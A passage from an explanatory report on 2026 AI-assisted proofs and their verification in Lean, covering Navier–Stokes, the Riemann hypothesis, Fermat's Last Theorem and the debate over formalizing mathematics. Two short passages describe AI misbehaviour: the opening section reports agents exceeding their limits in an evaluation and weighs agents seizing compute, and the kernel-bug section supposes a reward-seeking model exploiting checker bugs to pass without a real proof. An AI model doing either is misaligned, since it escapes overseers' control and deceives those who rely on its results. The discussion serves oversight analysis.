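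### Who decided how much to spend

Minsky's imagined machine takes over the world's computers to settle one conjecture. In OpenAI's account, people made every decision to use more computing power. They started the agents, moved them between problems and replaced the model with a stronger one. By 6 September, after the Lean check, the company regarded the project as complete. OpenAI's account is closer to Drexler's picture, in which somebody outside the search keeps setting the budget.

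Fixing the question did little to keep that budget small. In the earlier calculation, a machine that pays for its computers never plans to spend more than a proof is worth to it. The Clay Institute's million-dollar prize could have set that limit, but OpenAI spent more than a million dollars and said it would not claim the prize. A proof can be worth far more than the prize to a company competing with others. OpenAI wanted to show what its new model could do, and the rumour suggested that a competitor might solve the problem first.

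Competition between problems limited the computing used on some of them. OpenAI took agents off the other Millennium problems because Navier–Stokes looked more promising, so it was willing to leave a search unfinished. Running an agent on one problem meant not running it on another, which works like the charge for each computer in Minsky's example. But this competition only affected how OpenAI divided its computers among the problems. It did not limit the total, and OpenAI later used the same model on thousands of other questions.

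The public knows much less about what confined the agents. OpenAI says it kept the same "strict safeguards" as in all its evaluations of frontier models, "including monitoring and isolation". The most specific safeguard it describes is the stored copy of the internet. An agent cannot post a message or rent a machine through a stored page, but an agent that can also run code might find another way out if the isolation has a gap. OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their limits in a scored evaluation two months earlier, so a reference to the usual safeguards is not very reassuring on its own.

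In its announcement, OpenAI does not explain how the isolation worked, what the monitors looked for, or whether any agent tried to get around a restriction. The monitoring must have been largely automatic, because a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read what the agents wrote about Navier–Stokes (assuming about three-quarters of a word per token). The final proof passed Lean's check, but that gives no information about the rest of the text.

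The case is therefore better evidence about companies than about AI agents. It supports the fear that a single fixed question can attract very large resources, since a rumour and one encouraging result were enough for OpenAI to commit thousands of agents. It is weak evidence for or against the more specific fear that agents would seize those resources themselves. People gave these agents what they used, OpenAI describes no occasion when they could have obtained more computers without permission, and they found a proof within four days. The company also named no deadline or spending limit, so its account does not show when it would have stopped if the agents had kept failing.

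## The Riemann hypothesis: what checking 17 million lines established

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, the same day he and Buckmaster released their Navier–Stokes proof. He had found the Riemann proof with Anthropic's Claude, and he published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper. Within a day, other people had checked every step by machine, but none of them could explain why the hypothesis is true.

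### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, which starts out as a sum over the whole numbers. For any s above 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler found that this function also equals a product over the primes, with a factor 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) for each prime p, so mathematicians can use the function to study the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and studied where it equals zero. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2, so they all lie on one vertical line. People had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found them on the line, according to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), but there are infinitely many zeros, so checking them one by one could not prove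 the hypothesis.

The positions of the zeros limit how far the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. If the hypothesis holds, the error is less than √x · log x / (8π) for x of at least 2,657. That limit is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. If some zero had real part 0.8, the error would sometimes be roughly as large as x to the power 0.8, which is about 4 billion when x is a trillion.

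Alpöge also proved the matching statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that give information about primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. Mathematicians call this the generalized Riemann hypothesis, though many use that name for larger families of functions that his proof does not cover.

### Six weeks of work with Claude

The proof builds on an earlier proof of an easier, related hypothesis about curves over finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements). Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Stepanov's method for that case uses polynomials with repeated zeros. The idea is easiest to see for points on a line.

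1. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, if one counts a zero that is repeated m times as m zeros. For example, (x − 3)² has degree 2 and a double zero at 3.
2. Suppose someone wants to show that a set contains few points, and can build a polynomial of degree d that has a zero repeated at least m times at every point of the set.
3. If the set has N points, they account for at least m × N zeros, so N is at most d/m. With a degree of 1,000 and zeros repeated 50 times, the set has at most 20 points.

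A repeated zero is a point where a polynomial and some of its derivatives all equal zero. Whole numbers have no derivatives in this sense, so the method did not carry over to the original hypothesis. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another on a different space. For a weighted sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts.

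According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis. Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to a comparable situation in number theory. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

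Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance over several months. This view fits Anthropic's report in August that it had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis and got only a partial result. But that attempt came before OpenAI's October results, so Alpöge's guidance was not the only thing that changed. Repeating the work without him would be a better test.

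Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Many of them rarely update their forecasts, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude gave a 0.05% probability of a proof within a 40-day window. Although the hypothesis had been stated precisely and experts had studied it for 167 years, nobody had a useful estimate of how much work remained.

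Yudkowsky, whose early writing used the hypothesis as an example of a dangerous request, called the result a warning sign. He argued that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. The proof is good evidence for his claim as it applies to mathematics, where a kernel can check each step. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because tests that compare models are much less exact than proof checks, and because an expert guided Claude for part of the work.

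### Four questions about a proof "checked in Lean"

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard published four questions on Xena that people should ask whenever somebody reports that Lean has checked an AI-written proof.

1. Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit an error in the kernel?

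On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions in the proof's favour and declared "full confidence" that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Many of the detailed results come from Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who published his logs as he went. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows how far the checks had got by the evening of the announcement.

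Alpöge used Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis rather than writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes this statement, which has five parts.

- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s".
- `riemannZeta s = 0` restricts the claim to zeros of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` leaves out the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula gives −2, −4, −6 and so on.
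- `s ≠ 1` leaves out the one point where the zeta function has no value. Lean assigns it an arbitrary value there, and this condition keeps that value from mattering.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that s has real part 1/2.

People wrote and reviewed this definition before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped it to fit one. It is also short, because Mathlib already contained the zeta function. Other famous problems are harder to state in Lean. Buzzard mentions a proposed version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. A reader would have to check all those definitions to know what a proof had established.

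Maier reports that volunteers also combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. The inequality limits the sum of the divisors of any whole number above 5,040. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,880. This statement is easier to judge because it concerns only whole numbers and a simple formula, so anyone who doubts Lean's definition of the zeta function can look at it instead. It guards against errors in the same way as the sanity checks on the Erdős statements.

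Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules, the files that make up the proof, without an error. The communities wrote that dozens of people had done the same and had produced identical export files. An export file contains the finished proof as about 62 gigabytes of plain data, without the programs that built it. Checkers could therefore read it without running any code from the archive, which removed the danger that had led Buzzard to use a sandbox for the Fermat proof.

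Because many people compiled the code, the result also depended less on any one of them. The logs, commands and files from Sutherland's checks are public, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks. This matters because a sceptic could object that Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the company behind the proof.

In 17 million lines, a familiar name could refer to something other than its usual definition, so the theorem proved might not be the Riemann hypothesis. The community therefore wrote a separate file, called the challenge, that contains only the statement of the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, compared the challenge with what Alpöge's code proves and found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical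 to the official ones.

A proof can also rely on hidden assumptions, so Sutherland listed the axioms behind the theorems and found three, all standard in Lean. The first treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof treat objects as equal when they are equivalent under a chosen rule. The list contained no `sorry`, and the proof has no gap like the unchecked numerical profile in the second Navier–Stokes proof.

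**Validity.** Several kernels then judged the proof. The table gives results that Sutherland had recorded by the evening of 20 November.

| Checker | Description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | The reference version | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Written separately, in the language Rust | Accepted the full export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean by Carneiro | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
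| con-leche | Comes with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted the full export in just over three minutes |

Older versions of con-leche and of a related checker, con-ron, had stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they did not support one construction in it. The communities reported the next day that con-ron had also accepted the proof. Some runs took much longer. One Comparator run was still unfinished on 24 November, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). No checker rejected the proof, and Maier quotes Sutherland as putting the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

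Finding the proof took about six weeks with a leading AI model, while most of the checking took less than a day on computers a university can provide. This difference matters for trust as well as cost, because people who could never have found the proof could check it themselves.

### Errors in proof checkers

Running so many kernels on one proof was a reasonable precaution, because Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof four months earlier. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture, which mathematicians believe is true, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof relied on a soundness bug, an error that lets a checker accept something false.

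Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the example to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. This is the most serious form such a bug can take, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. De Moura stresses that the bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic.

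The same file had also passed a version of nanoda that was a week out of date and had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still offer protection, because the false proof needed two unrelated errors, but that users have to keep both programs current. An AI system specialized in cybersecurity was then used to search Lean's kernel and found more bugs. Nanoda caught all of them, and the developers have since fixed them. A presentation from Lean (2026) explains that having several kernels is useful because when two of them disagree, at least one has an error that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

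Independent kernels protect better against accidents than against a deliberate search. If two kernels each have a 1% chance of accepting a random invalid proof, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept it only once in 10,000 times. But a prover that tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever passes can find an invalid proof that both accept, either by chance or by searching for one.

A reward-seeking model could exploit an error in the kernel to succeed without proving anything. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that some people had this worry about AI agents and Lean, but he calls it theoretical because he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He works on Lean, so he would probably have heard of a well-known case, but not of an exploit that nobody noticed. His report is reassuring about how agents behave today, but it gives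 no reason to rely on their restraint.

A better safeguard is a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Such a proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof", including mistakes nobody has thought to look for. It also addresses doubts about Lean's logic, which checking with several ordinary kernels cannot do because they all apply the same rules.

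Carneiro had been working on a verified checker for years, but his correctness proof was still unfinished in the summer of 2026. Breitner, who was on leave before the birth of his first child, tried another approach with Claude. He first had Claude modify nanoda to justify each of its steps in ordinary set theory. After a few weeks the modified program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, so he gave it up. He then created con-leche, which was proved correct as a whole and so doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. He had only just finished it when Alpöge announced his proof.

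The correctness proofs for con-leche and con-ron assume that set theory contains no contradiction. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The assumption is also familiar. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, points to a 1997 paper showing that one can translate ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and that logic back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. Anyone who rejects the Riemann proof because of this assumption would also have to doubt much of modern mathematics. A hardware fault is still possible, but it would have had to affect many different machines in the same way.

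### A correct proof that nobody could explain

None of the four questions concerns why the hypothesis is true. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. The archive contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. Alpöge had mentioned a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. He later said the mention was a joke. According to Radar Digital, the pages exist, but he never considered them a serious account of the proof.

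Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) disagrees with the remark in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. Persiflage argues that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, which was not possible in the past, and that throwing a correct proof away would help nobody. Persiflage also tells students that "understanding is the goal", and ends the post by saying that the work on RH can now begin.

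For anyone who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true, the work ended on 21 November. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading the proof. This was the bounded goal, and the kernels could check whether it had been reached. Understanding the proof has no comparable end. A number theorist might want to know which steps are essential, whether the method works for other functions, or why a chain of √X lifts is the right length. No program can certify that people understand a proof well enough, and each answer tends to raise further questions.

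Mathematicians also disagree about how much a machine check should convince someone who has not read the proof. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). In his view, he knows a theorem is true only after he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Mathematicians seldom meet this standard for results outside their own field. One of Persiflage's readers pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands the whole proof. A Lean check also differs from most appeals to authority because a doubter can rerun it, although doing so gives the same result and no new insight.

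A proof in prose has the opposite problem, because experts can discuss its ideas from the first page but can only establish whether the argument works by long and careful reading. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that aims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis by a different route, without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft within about eight hours. Persiflage was cautious about these reports because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

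### Shortening and explaining the proof

Alpöge wrote in his announcement that he expected others to simplify the argument enormously, "likely immediately". Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes one of the first attempts, a volunteer project called rh-trim, which tried to delete everything that the main theorem does not use. It removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. Alpöge said on 23 November that simplification was proving harder than he had expected.

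Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version that was rewritten instead of trimmed. It comes in two editions, and the table includes the original for comparison.

| Version | Lines of Lean | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | About 17 million | 175,187 |
| Readable edition, with explanations for people | About 300,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition, with as little code as possible | About 76,000 | 792 |

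Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, and that an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can build the new, compact version in one or two hours. The theorems were unchanged, so people could repeat the earlier checks without any new debate about the statement. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran them on the compact version and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all six kernels had accepted it by 26 November.

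The proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, which shows that we can learn little about a theorem from the length of its first proof. A valid proof sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, which could be far shorter. Even the compact edition is many times longer than the theorem's statement, which fits on two lines. Jay says that only 6.6% of the original code belonged to the final argument, and that the rest built the tools it needed, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Answering this very narrow question took a large part of modern number theory.

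Shorter code is easier to study, but it does not yet explain the proof. Rubinstein has also written a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, with help from Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. He deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements in classical language but does not prove any of them outright. The Lean code establishes that the hypothesis is true, but the guide has gaps that a mathematician cannot yet fill by reading.

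Even when such a guide is complete, it can differ from the code it is meant to explain. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that a successful Lean check may reveal nothing about the written argument that an AI translated into Lean. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch did not undermine the theorem, which Lean had checked, but people still needed to check the written proof. They will also need to check any written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

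The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as an active problem on 25 November, according to Radar Digital. To win the institute's million-dollar prize, a proof must appear in an eligible publication, two years must pass, and mathematicians must widely accept it. A code archive and a four-page note on a personal website are unlikely to count as publication, so the institute will probably not award the prize before the end of 2028.

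## Fermat's Last Theorem: from formalizing one proof to formalizing all of mathematics

Mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem without Lean. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor, and published the result in 1995. Number theorists have accepted the proof since.

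Putting an accepted proof into Lean is the most bounded task in the field. Everyone agrees on the statement, and anyone can look up the steps of the proof. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps a list, now about 20 years old, of 100 theorems that people use to measure the progress of proof assistants. By the summer of 2026, Fermat's Last Theorem was the only one on the list that nobody had formalized.

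Formalizing a proof sometimes settles a real doubt. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to find out whether a difficult proof was correct. Volunteers finished it in July 2022. Fermat's Last Theorem raised no such doubt. "Everyone knows the proof is fine", wrote Buzzard in his slides *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*

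### Five years and eleven days

Buzzard had talked about formalizing the proof in Lean since 2017, and in 2024 a British research council gave him about £1 million to work on it for five years. He describes three commitments in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena. Lean can certify only the first, which was to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. He also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document through which people could explore the proof.

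On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had formalized the whole theorem, which completed Wiedijk's list.

| | Buzzard's project | Anthropic's run |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five years from 2024 | 7 to 17 August 2026 |
| Resources | About £1 million | About six billion output tokens |
| Proof followed | A modern proof, using ideas of Khare, Taylor and others | The 1995 account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor of Wiles's argument |
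| What the proof may assume | Results known in the 1980s | Only Lean's standard axioms |

The 1995 argument is a proof by contradiction. It is enough to rule out solutions when n is 4 or an odd prime, because every n above 2 is a multiple of one of these.

1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. From these numbers one can write down the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
2. A theorem of Barry Mazur's shows that a certain structure attached to the curve does not break into simpler parts.
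3. Wiles's argument then shows that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form.
4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's shows that a modular form of one particularly simple kind must also exist.
5. No form of that kind exists, so there was no solution to begin with.

Claude's version works only for primes 17 and above. An earlier Lean project had already covered every odd prime below 37, so together they leave no gap.

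Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a shared map of theorem statements and their dependencies. Dozens of agents used the map to choose what to prove next. Other agents usually checked that a new statement was true before work on it began, and they caught several false ones. People wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasional comments on priorities.

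The formalization has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the final theorem depends on 29,511 other theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Anthropic's agents used less than a twentieth as many output tokens as OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes. The two companies' models differ, but formalizing a known proof unsurprisingly took less work than finding a new one.

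The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take, even with a published proof to follow. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

### What others can do with the code

Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and carried on with his own project. He wrote on Xena that, mathematically, the work "tells us essentially nothing", because he was already 99.9% sure of the proof. He was excited instead by the prospect of machines checking the rest of the research literature, including papers that rely on results "known to the experts".

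The code is hard to reuse, partly because the agents had a precise goal. They proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs. On the fourth day, for example, an agent noticed that a lemma about a broad class of curves would require Ribet's theorem, which, according to the plan, would take months. It found a shortcut that works only for the Frey curve, which is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem but doesn't help a mathematician who needs the lemma for a different curve.

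Anthropic quotes Buzzard as saying that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon", since the proof has many layers. Six weeks later he co-signed an essay saying that this code "probably has little ongoing value". The two remarks are compatible, because the agents could build on one another's layers when every layer helped prove the same theorem, but an outsider usually wants to use the code for something else.

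### The case for formalizing everything quickly

The speed of the Fermat run encouraged people who wanted to formalize much more mathematics. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) supports mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which would put all known mathematics into Lean. Lichtman compares the project to the Human Genome Project and estimates that it would need about 10 billion lines of code.

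Asher's main argument is that people keep formalizing the same background mathematics. For example, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture is short but relies on class field theory, a branch of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A Lean version that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while a complete version took 1.2 million. A shared library would let people formalize such a theory once and then import it.

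Buzzard had raised another argument for speed in February, in his forum thread *sloplib* (2026). AI was solving Erdős problems in Lean, but it could not attempt questions from the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory, because nobody had written the definitions needed to state them. He asked what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained a huge, ugly library that contained those definitions. The questions a formal prover can work on therefore depend on which definitions its library contains.

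Writing 10 billion lines, about 770 times the length of the Fermat code, no longer looks impossible. If each Fermat-length portion took 11 days, one team of agents would need 23 years, but eight teams could finish in about three. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, also reports that he and a collaborator formalized his 145-page paper in about 36 hours. Compiling the code would be a bigger problem. The Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours to compile on a machine with 96 processor cores, so 770 times as much code would occupy that machine for almost six months.

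### The case for care

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support that goal but object to rushing it. All seven authors are prominent in the Lean and Mathlib community. They argue that when nobody doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people use it to do more mathematics, for example by finding generalizations or improving a concept.

Their main example is Maryna Viazovska's theorem about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. A team was formalizing it by hand when the company Math, Inc. finished it with its AI system, Gauss. In *Scaling up autoformalization*, Lichtman (2026) says Gauss "assisted" the team. Avigad and colleagues say the company "tried to hijack" the project. They also say the team found it easier to throw the AI code away and start again, still with help from AI, than to clean it up.

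They go further, saying that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". They fear that a failed project would waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make a second attempt harder. In Buzzard's thread, Chris Birkbeck suggested one way this could happen: people who wrote a better version might get little credit because an AI had already "done" the theorem.

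There is good evidence that hasty code is hard to use, but weaker evidence that it does lasting damage. The sphere-packing team carried on despite the competing version. Anthropic rewrote the Riemann proof five days after its release, which also suggests that people can replace bad code later.

But the Riemann proof was easier to replace than a library would be, because only its final theorem had to stay the same. Once other projects depend on a library, changing one of its definitions can break thousands of proofs. This is the best reason to choose definitions carefully at the start, although it becomes less compelling as AI gets better at repairing broken proofs.

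The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Asher also wants a library that defines each concept once, and *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) reports that the seven authors think most of mathematics could be in Lean within three years. The camps mainly disagree about whether high standards have to come first.

### Two definitions of a prime number

Prime numbers show why definitions matter. Here are two ways to define them in Lean, where ∣ means "divides" and ∨ means "or".

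```
def NoSmallerFactors (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

def DividesAFactor (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ a b : ℕ, p ∣ a * b → p ∣ a ∨ p ∣ b
```

Under the first, which is taught in school, p is prime if only 1 and p divide it. Under the second, p is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides one of the factors. The number 6 fails this test because it divides 3 × 4 but neither 3 nor 4. Both definitions describe the same numbers, so both are faithful to what mathematicians mean by "prime", and Lean accepts either.

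To show that 7 is prime by the first definition, one checks that 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 do not divide it. The second definition covers infinitely many products. An extra argument reduces them to the 36 products of the remainders 1 to 6, which is still more to check than five divisions. For 101, the first definition takes 99 divisions and the second takes 10,000 products.

The second definition is better for proving that a number has only one factorization into primes. Suppose two products of primes are equal, and take a prime p from the first. Since p divides the second product, by definition it divides one of the primes there, so those two primes must be equal. We can then cancel them and repeat the argument. With the first definition, we must prove Euclid's lemma, which is that p has the second property, before we can use this argument.

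1. Suppose p divides ab but does not divide a. Since only 1 and p divide p, the greatest common divisor of p and a is 1.
2. By a theorem about greatest common divisors, there are whole numbers x and y, possibly negative, with px + ay = 1.
3. Multiply by b to get pbx + aby = b. Since p divides both terms on the left, it divides b.

Once a library contains a proof that two definitions of a prime are equivalent, its users can switch between them. If two projects choose different definitions and nobody proves them equivalent, neither project can use the other's theorems about primes. The proof takes a few lines for primes, but it can be a substantial project for the objects of modern number theory.

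The choice matters even more when someone generalizes to other number systems. Consider numbers of the form m + n√−5, where m and n are whole numbers. In this system 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 cannot be broken into smaller factors, but it divides the second product without dividing either factor. The definitions therefore disagree, and factorization is no longer unique. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that failed because he assumed unique factorization in number systems that do not always have it.

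Mathlib defines both ideas, as `Irreducible` and `Prime`, and includes a theorem that they agree for the natural numbers. Its contributors knew that mathematicians would need both because they knew how mathematicians use primes. For a new concept, somebody has to guess which theorems people will want to prove.

### Why a library has no pass mark

A library's maintainers can measure several things, but none of them shows that the library is good. The number of lines is a poor measure, since a badly written library has more lines. Coverage is a better measure when there is a fixed text to cover. In November 2026 Axiom Math released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry with about 7,500 pages. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, the Lean version has about 16 million lines, and permanent labels link each declaration to the original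 text. Anyone can check whether a labelled result is missing. But the company says the library's value lies in its reuse in future proofs, which the labels cannot establish.

Mathematicians keep publishing, so the body of mathematics to be formalized keeps growing. For this reason, Mayeux (2026) proposes a "continuously updated" collection in *Formalizing all indexed mathematics as a benchmark for general reasoning*. Counting how often people import a definition would be informative, but only years later, and it would not show whether another definition would have served them better.

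Alonso lists the seven authors' ten values for a good library, which include avoiding duplication, generalizing theorems and documenting the code. People can apply these values well or badly, but they can't fully satisfy them. For example, they can nearly always generalize a theorem further, and at some point the general version becomes harder to use than the special one.

Tau Ceti, a library written entirely by AI systems, comes closest to an automatic test of quality. AI reviewers examine each contribution for generality, reuse and the design of its definitions, then approve it, request changes or block it. Their verdicts are judgments rather than proofs, so human judges also compare the reviews. People write the roadmaps that determine which mathematics the agents formalize, as well as the reviewers' criteria, which they revise as they learn what works. The Fermat agents finished when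 Lean accepted one theorem, but Tau Ceti's agents will have work as long as people keep adding to the roadmaps.

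## Hilbert's problems: how mathematicians decide what is worth proving

People write the roadmaps that Tau Ceti's agents follow, and mathematicians listed what to prove long before machines could use such lists. The best-known list is David Hilbert's. On 8 August 1900 Hilbert, a professor at Göttingen, told a congress in Paris which problems he hoped mathematicians would solve in the new century. He had time for ten and later published all 23. Mathematicians have had 126 years to work on them, so the list is a good test of whether anyone can set a research agenda in advance.

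### What Hilbert wanted from a problem

Hilbert (*Mathematical Problems*, 1900) wanted problems that could be explained to "the first man whom you meet on the street" and that were hard enough to tempt people but not hopeless. He preferred definite, special problems because he thought they attracted the most interest and had the most lasting influence. He required a solution to follow in a finite number of steps from exactly stated assumptions, which is close to what a proof assistant's kernel checks.

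Hilbert said that a problem's value is difficult and often impossible to judge in advance, because it depends on what science gains from the problem. His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which he called "very special and apparently unimportant". Work on it led Ernst Kummer to invent ideal numbers, which restore unique factorization in number systems where it fails. By 1900 the theory that grew out of them was central to number theory, although nobody proved Fermat's theorem for another 95 years.

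Hilbert also thought the supply of problems was inexhaustible, and his eighth entry shows why. It includes the Riemann hypothesis and describes what mathematicians should do after proving it. They should examine more closely the errors in estimates of the number of primes, then perhaps attempt Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), and then ask whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The proof of November 2026 therefore completed only the first part of the entry.

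### What became of the list

The third problem was solved quickly and in the form Hilbert had asked for. Two triangles with the same base and height have the same area, and one can always be cut into pieces that form the other. Hilbert suspected that this fails for tetrahedra, which are pyramids with a triangular base. To prove it, he asked for two tetrahedra of equal base and height that cannot be cut into matching pieces, even after identical pieces are added to both. Max Dehn found such a pair the same year.

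Two tetrahedra inside a cube with sides of length 1 illustrate Dehn's idea in modern form. The first has its vertices at the four corners on a path along three edges from one corner of the cube to the opposite corner. The second has its vertices at one corner of the cube and the three corners next to it. Each has half a face of the cube as its base and a height of 1.

1. Measure the angle between the two faces that meet at each edge. In the first tetrahedron every angle is 45°, 60° or 90°. The second has three angles of 90° and three of about 54.74°, at edges of length √2.
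2. Give each angle a score, so that scores add when angles add, 180° scores 0, and the 54.74° angle scores 1. This is possible because that angle is not a rational fraction of 180°. Four angles of 45° make 180°, so 45° must score 0, and so must 60° and 90°.
3. For each solid, multiply the length of every edge by the score of its angle, and add the results. Cutting the solid does not change the total. A cut only divides the length or angle of an old edge, and the angles around a new edge add up to 180° or 360°, which score 0.
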